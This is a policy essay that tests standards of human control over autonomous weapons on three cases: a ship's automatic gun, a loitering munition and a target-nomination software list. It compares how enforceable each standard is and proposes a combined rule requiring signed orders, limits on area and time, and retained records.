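A frigate is 60 kilometres from land when its captain receives warning of a missile attack. Her staff confirm that the nearest air route is 40 kilometres away and that no friendly aircraft are nearby. She then switches the ship's gun to automatic mode for ten minutes. The gun will fire at any object approaching faster than a set speed on a course that could hit the ship. A missile flying at 300 metres a second would come over the horizon 15 kilometres away and arrive 50 seconds later. The gun can reach it only over the last 1.5 kilometres, which the missile covers in five seconds. An operator watches the display and can stop the gun at any time.

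On land, a commander sends a loitering munition to spend two hours searching 20 square kilometres of farmland for one model of lorry-mounted missile launcher. Images from just before the launch show 40 civilian vehicles on the roads, and her staff expect another 40 to set out during the search. The munition mistakes one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a launcher, so its chance of hitting a civilian vehicle is at most about 8%. It carries one warhead and destroys itself if it has found nothing after two hours. The commander has trained with it, knows these figures and accepts that she will answer for the result. Five minutes after launch, the enemy jams the radio link, as she expected, and it stays down.

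The third case is a decision-support system that searches phone records and movements for suspected fighters and nominates them for attack. An officer sees a name, a photograph and a score, and approves or rejects each person in 20 seconds. He cannot open the records behind the score. A strike team later attacks each approved person at the address the software supplies. The team estimates the harm to others at that address but does not check again who the person is. The officer reviews 360 names in two hours. If one name in ten is wrong, the disputed figure reported for Lavender, and he catches a quarter of the mistakes, he will reject nine of the people the software wrongly nominated and approve the other 27.

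The baseline for comparison is a strict reading of meaningful human control, close to the conditions the International Committee for Robot Arms Control set out in 2014. A person must understand the target area, take part in the decision on each target with time to deliberate, and be able to call off the attack.

| Standard | Ship's gun | Munition with no link | List of names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict meaningful human control | Fails | Fails | Fails |
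| Appropriate human judgement | Meets | Meets | Outside its scope |
| Tracking with tracing | Meets | Fails on tracking | Fails on tracking |
| Decisions fixed before launch | Meets | Meets, narrowly | Fails |
| Limits on the weapon | Meets | Fails on civilians nearby | Outside its scope |
| Geneva wording | Meets | Disputed | Probably outside its scope |

Whether a weapon or strike meets one of these standards does not determine whether the strike is lawful.

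### The gun

The gun fails only the strict baseline, since nobody takes part in the decision to fire at each missile. This is a problem with the baseline more than with the gun, because requiring a person to deliberate would mostly endanger the crew. Roff and Moyes's milder reading would probably allow the gun.

Under the American standard, the captain exercised appropriate judgement when she checked the sky and chose to switch on the gun. The gun needs no senior review because it is an operator-supervised weapon that defends a crewed ship against equipment. This exemption depends on how the gun is used, and the directive makes regional commanders responsible for ensuring that nobody uses or modifies an exempt weapon for other purposes without specific approval. If the captain wanted to use automatic mode to hunt patrol boats near a harbour, she would need that approval first.

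The gun meets the tracking condition because the facts that trigger it, speed and course, are close to the reasons for shooting, and because the captain excluded most of the objects that could fool it. It meets the tracing condition because she understands the mode and expects to answer for it. The gun is also an easy case for those who want decisions fixed before launch, since its crew can rehearse raids in slow motion and a manufacturer can readily show that it outperforms a person who has five seconds to aim.

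The gun also stays within the ICRC's limits. Missiles are military objectives by nature, the gun operates for ten minutes, a supervisor is present and there are no civilians in range. The Geneva wording probably covers the gun because it defines systems by what they can do, and the gun could hit a crewed aircraft even though it usually destroys objects with nobody inside. The captain's decision and the operator's switch provide control and human judgement.

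This agreement depends on the sea being empty. If the frigate sailed through a busy strait beneath an air route, using the gun would violate the ICRC's restriction on situations. It might also fail the tracking condition, because an operator would have little chance of noticing a helicopter and stopping the gun within five seconds. The American standard could still allow automatic mode there, provided the captain had considered the traffic and IHL permitted the attack.

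### The munition

The munition fails the baseline because its commander cannot call it off and never sees its target. It meets the American standard because she judged the weapon, the area and the risk with good information. The directive requires an engagement to finish within the time and area she intended, and losing the link does not prevent that. The munition would have needed senior review twice, but the directive does not rule out an 8% risk.

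The munition fails the tracking condition because it cannot respond to new reasons. If a bus parks beside the launcher or the two sides agree to a cease-fire, it will still attack. It meets the tracing condition because the commander understands the weapon and accepts responsibility, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require both conditions.

It is harder to say whether the commander's advance decisions were good enough. She can write down the limits, the error rate and what the munition will do without a communications link, as Devitt proposes. Roorda would also ask whether she can be convinced that the attack will be lawful when half the vehicles the munition may meet have not yet set out. She can reasonably answer yes for a two-hour search, because traffic on farm roads is fairly predictable over that time, but she could not if the search lasted a week.

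The munition violates only one of the ICRC's limits, the one on situations of use. The ICRC would allow it only where there are no civilians, and this area has 40 civilian vehicles at the start. The munition meets the other limits: a missile launcher is military by nature, the area is small, the time is short, there is one warhead, and the munition destroys itself if it has found no target after two hours. China's much narrower ban would not cover the munition.

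The Geneva wording does not settle the question. The definition covers the munition, because the chair said, according to the United Nations transcript for 4 September, that a class of targets falls within it. Turkey said in the same debate that the text does not preclude autonomous functions within parameters that a human has already authorised, and on that view the commander has done enough. Norway and Pakistan would object that she kept no way to act on a new judgement.

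Two changes to the case show how the standards differ. If the link were restored and somebody watched the video, the munition could meet the tracking condition and satisfy Norway and Pakistan, but it would still fail the ICRC's test because the civilian vehicles would be present. If the commander instead sent it over empty desert without a link, it would meet the ICRC's limits but still would not respond to a cease-fire. An engineer could therefore address the Delft philosophers' condition with a jam-resistant radio and the ICRC's limits by restricting where the munition can fly.

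### The list of names

On these figures, the munition has at most an 8% chance of one wrongful strike in two hours, while the officer wrongly approves 27 people in the same time. The comparison is rough because the error rates are assumptions and a strike team may never reach everyone on the list. Still, the case with the most human approvals could easily be the most dangerous, and three of the standards do not cover it.

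The American directive covers only weapons, so it does not apply to the software. It does apply to the guided bomb that the strike team drops, but the bomb counts as semi-autonomous because a person selected the target, so it needs no senior review. The Pentagon's general AI principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" from its personnel but do not define those levels.

The ICRC's limits do not apply here, because they cover autonomous weapons and a person approves every target. ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a 3 December blog post, renewed the call for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC had warned in August that police forces might also adopt such weapons, although human rights law allows police to use force only as a last resort. A ban would prohibit a drone that hunted for people by itself, but it would not affect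 this officer.

*Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) quotes the definition that the Geneva group adopted in September. The definition covers weapons and technological components "operating together" that can kill "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The officer intervenes for every name, and the quoted wording sets no minimum for what he must know or how long he must look, so 20 seconds is probably enough to take the system outside the definition.

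Aurel Sari, the article's author, thinks some of this software might be covered after all. Earlier drafts referred to "functionally integrated" components, which suggested that a component counted only if the weapon could not work without it. A weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not count, because the battery can fire without it. The new phrase refers to components that operate together, which can be connected much more loosely. Sari argues that sensors and analytical software might count because they can contribute to an attack. States might then have to give them a legal weapons review. The chair maintained that the new phrase meant the same as the old one.

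Sari's reading would matter most if the nomination software sent targets to a drone that could also attack without approval. The combination could then kill without human intervention, even if the army always used the approval step. Similarly, the American directive's exemption for semi-autonomous weapons does not cover weapons that also have an autonomous mode. But here nothing can attack until the officer and the strike team have acted, so even Sari's broad reading probably doesn't cover this system.

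These definitions give governments an incentive to add a weak human check to a weapon, because doing so could exempt it from rules on autonomous weapons. Suppose the air force adds a working radio link to the loitering munition and makes it wait for an operator to press a button. If the munition has no other mode, it becomes semi-autonomous and needs no senior review, and it probably falls outside the Geneva definition. Yet an operator who sees only a label and a blurred image for 20 seconds adds very little protection.

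The remaining standards do cover the list, and it fails them. It fails the tracking condition because the officer would usually have approved the same name if the facts had been different. It might satisfy the tracing condition if the person who set the minimum score knew the error rate and expected to answer for it. It fails Roorda's test for advance decisions because the officer cannot assess the intelligence, though it would pass a rule that only required planning before an attack. It fails the strict baseline because the officer lacks information and time.

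According to *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the Korean news weekly 한겨레21, Pakistan's delegates to the Geneva talks distinguished human judgement from human control in 2025. They defined judgement as answering questions such as whether a target is lawful and whether the expected harm is excessive, and control as the ability to act on the answers. By these definitions, the officer has control because he can refuse any name, but he lacks judgement because he cannot answer the questions. His case might be better suited to the wider UN discussions on military AI, which *AI in the Military Domain* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026) describes as a new addition to the existing talks.

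### Who could prove a breach

The table compares the standards as they stood in early December 2026. For decisions fixed before launch, it uses Britain's JSP 936, the most detailed official version. For limits on the weapon, it uses the ICRC's proposal as if states had made it a treaty.

| Standard | Who is bound | Legal force | What would show a breach | Who can see that evidence | What follows |
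|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict meaningful human control | Nobody by treaty | A principle that some scholars consider customary law | A person approved a target without the knowledge or time to judge it | The attacking force | Criticism, or prosecution if the strike was also a war crime |
| Appropriate human judgement | The Pentagon's staff, services and commands | Internal order | Missing reviews, tests or training, or a careless launch | The Pentagon, and congressional committees in part | Discipline, or refusal to field the weapon |
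| Tracking with tracing | Nobody | None | The system acts the same when the relevant facts change, or nobody both understood it and expected to answer | The attacking force and its suppliers | Moral blame |
| Decisions fixed before launch (JSP 936) | British ministry staff | Internal directive | No record of who is accountable, or use outside the approved context | The ministry | Internal action |
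| Limits on the weapon | States that joined the treaty | Binding, if adopted | A strike on the wrong type of target, or outside the area or time | The attacking force, and outsiders in part | Claims between states, and prosecution at home if the treaty required it |
| Geneva wording | Nobody beyond existing law | Consensus report | No human assessed whether the attack would be lawful | The attacking force | Diplomatic criticism |

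Meaningful human control is hard to enforce because a breach is largely a person's failure to think about a decision, which others can't observe directly. The officer who spent 20 seconds on each decision is an exception, because his computer records when he opened and closed each file. Making 360 decisions in two hours is strong evidence of poor review, even if he insists he thought hard about each one. However, the army owns the computer that holds this evidence.

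The American policy is stronger than it looks in the table for weapons that go through senior review, because three officials sign documents that an inspector can find. It is weaker for the gun, which is exempt from that review and leaves only ordinary purchasing documents. A bad decision by the captain would breach her duty of care, and her own superiors would judge the breach.

Tracking and tracing could supply the most informative evidence, because investigators could rerun the munition's software with a bus beside the launcher and question the commander about the munition's error rate. But they would need access to the software and the power to make the commander answer. A parliament that adopted the conditions as a purchasing rule could require both before the weapon entered service.

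Under JSP 936, a missing document would show a breach, so an inspector would not need to establish what anyone was thinking. But staff can adapt requirements after assessing the added risk, so a complete file may contain a justification for departing from a requirement instead of a record of compliance. The ministry judges whether the justification is good enough.

Limits on the weapon are the only alternative in the table for which outsiders might collect much of the proof themselves. A video could show that the munition had struck 30 kilometres outside its permitted area, but outsiders would also need its launch time to prove that it had exceeded its two-hour limit. For penalties, states could copy the rule in the 1997 mine treaty, which requires members to punish violations on their own territory.

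The Geneva text is now weaker than it might have been. Under the December 2025 text from the GGE on LAWS, states "must ensure effective internal mechanisms" to investigate and report incidents that may have violated IHL. On 3 September, according to a United Nations transcript, the chair said he had reduced one of the last paragraphs to its essence "without dictating or interfering in internal matters". The text also lost its requirements for traceability and explainability. Moon A-young of the Korean peace group PEACEMOMO, who watched the final talks, told 한겨레21 that this weakened the basis for establishing the cause of an accident.

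### Do flexible standards win agreement?

A common view of these talks is that states have to choose between flexible standards, which win agreement, and precise ones, which are enforceable. The September report seems to confirm that flexibility wins agreement, because the group reached consensus only after cutting several precise measures, including the June draft's limit on how many engagements a weapon could carry out by itself.

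But many states had been willing to accept the more detailed text. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 countries did, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). France and Germany were among the original 42, but Britain was not, according to Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*. A minority of states withheld support because of the detail, and under the consensus rule a single state can block the text.

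The group also dropped flexible provisions, including the ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit "as required by IHL". That clause contains no number and leaves much to each state's interpretation, but some governments still opposed it because it implied a duty they did not want. 한겨레21 reports that Israel objected to making foresight of a weapon's effects a condition of lawful use, while the United States thought the clause duplicated another. Austria replied that the clause had long been in the text without objection.

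The dispute over traceability also suggests that vagueness was not the main problem. On 2 September, Russia, India and Israel complained that terms such as "traceability" and "explainability" were unclear. The next day, a representative of the University of Nottingham offered definitions already used in robotics, where traceability means recording, preserving and reconstructing a system's inputs, outputs and behaviour. The group removed the terms anyway.

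Much of the flexibility also came from the report's lack of legal force. According to the United Nations transcript, Portugal told the meeting that "we are not negotiating a treaty" and that this gave delegations more room to compromise. States that accepted "control and human judgment" in a report may therefore refuse the same words in a protocol. Austria was also concerned about leaving the details to governments. It wanted to avoid "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations", according to the United Nations record of the preparatory meeting.

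States can agree to precise arms limits even when they have a great deal to hide from each other. In the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The treaty let each side inspect the other, and by 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles. Each government wanted the other's missiles eliminated more than it wanted to keep its own. Few states with advanced autonomous weapons seem to have that preference about them yet, and looser treaty wording will not change that.

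### Are precise standards enforceable?

The same treaty later showed that a precise limit is hard to enforce when outsiders cannot measure compliance. The United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile beyond the 500-kilometre limit, and Russia said the missile's range was 480 kilometres. Inspection rights had ended in 2001, so nobody could settle the question to both sides' satisfaction, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. A two-hour limit on a munition would have the same weakness if only its owner knew the launch time.

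The American War Powers Resolution of 1973 gives a president 60 days to end military "hostilities" that Congress has not authorised. In 2011 the Obama administration continued its operations in Libya beyond the deadline by arguing that they did not amount to hostilities. The resolution set an exact deadline but did not define "hostilities", so the dispute was over whether the deadline applied. If a rule on autonomous weapons left "human intervention" undefined, a government that disliked a limit on area or time could similarly argue that an operator's brief approval took the weapon outside the rule.

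Flexible rules can be enforced if somebody has the power to investigate. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 both define the forbidden material largely by its purpose, so the same substance may be legal in a laboratory but illegal in a shell. The biological treaty has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining it. The chemical treaty requires declarations and has a permanent inspectorate, which verified the destruction of all declared stockpiles by 2023. The comparison is imperfect because the chemical treaty also contains precise lists, and Syria used chemical weapons after joining. But inspection explains more of the difference between the two treaties' records than the precision of their central bans does.

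Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 is a closer model for human judgement. It obliges employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable", a standard about as flexible as "appropriate". Inspectors can enter a workplace and demand documents, and in a prosecution the employer, who holds the records, has to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. With autonomous weapons, the burden usually falls on victims or foreign investigators, who have to prove what happened inside an organisation that keeps its files secret.

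Flexible rules have limits even where courts and police can enforce them. In the late 1990s Montana had no numerical daytime highway speed limit for cars and required drivers only to be "reasonable and prudent". A patrolman ticketed a man for driving at 85 miles an hour, and in 1998 the state's supreme court struck down the rule because drivers could not tell from it what speed was illegal. Montana then adopted a numerical limit. A commander who might face prison for misjudging what was "appropriate" could make the same complaint, so a criminal offence needs more precise wording than a duty on a ministry.

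The trade-off is therefore weaker than commonly thought. States resist burdensome duties whether the wording is loose or exact. A standard is enforceable when someone outside the chain of command can either measure the breach or demand the records, and precise wording helps mostly with measurement.

### A rule built from three standards

Some of the standards fit together easily. Limits on the weapon reduce what a commander has to foresee, advance decisions record what she foresaw, and the tracing condition ensures that she understood it. A rule that used all three could read:

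1. Before anyone launches a weapon that selects its own targets, or attacks a target that software has proposed, a named officer must sign an order.
2. The order must set the type of target, the area, the time when permission ends and the largest number of strikes. No order may cover more than 20 square kilometres or two hours, and the weapon must stop at the limits by itself.
3. The officer must have passed a test on the current version of the weapon or software, including its known mistakes, and must accept in writing the duty to answer for the results.
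4. The armed force must keep the order, the test result and the machine's log. If it cannot produce them after a strike, it has broken the rule.

The signed order comes from the proposals for decisions before launch. The maximum area and time come from the limits on the weapon, and the test and the acceptance come from tracing. The last clause adds traceability and copies the burden of proof from Britain's safety law. The figures are illustrative, and negotiators would need different ones for deserts, towns and the open sea.

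The frigate's captain could comply by signing a new order every two hours while the threat lasted. The munition would barely comply, since it would operate at the maximum area and time allowed, but it would do so even with its link cut. The rule covers proposed targets as well as weapons that fire by themselves, so the officer with the list of names could no longer avoid it by approving the targets himself. He would have to know that one name in ten was wrong and answer for the people he approved as targets.

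The reviewer could still approve each name in 20 seconds. A minimum review time would be precise and easy to check, but he could get around it by leaving each file open without reading it. Planting false names in the list and counting how many he rejected would test his judgement more directly.

The other standards are harder to add. The strict reading of meaningful human control would rule out the gun. American policy rejects fixed minimums, so the United States would probably object first to the maximum area and time. The tracking condition can conflict with a signed order, because it requires a system to respond to reasons the officer may not have considered, while the order limits the system to what she decided. The two are compatible if the munition may depart from its orders only by holding fire, for instance when it detects a bus beside the launcher. This would not work for the gun,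 because the ship could be sunk if the gun held fire. The ICRC's restriction to places without civilians would fit and make the rule much safer, but it would also ban the munition, and fewer armed forces would accept it.

The clause on records is the weakest, because proving a breach of any other clause depends largely on it. The attacking force writes the order, runs the test and keeps the log, so it could write a compliant order after a bad strike. As a partial remedy, the force could send an outside body a digital fingerprint of each order before launch. The fingerprint would reveal nothing about the target, but investigators could later use it to check whether the order had changed.

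A force could also launch without an order and claim that a person had found the target unaided. Foreign investigators would need a leak, a defector or a captured munition to disprove the claim. A country's own parliamentary committee or military court may be able to demand files and question soldiers under oath. The rule would therefore be easier to enforce as national law than as a treaty, but only in states whose courts and parliaments are willing to confront the armed forces.
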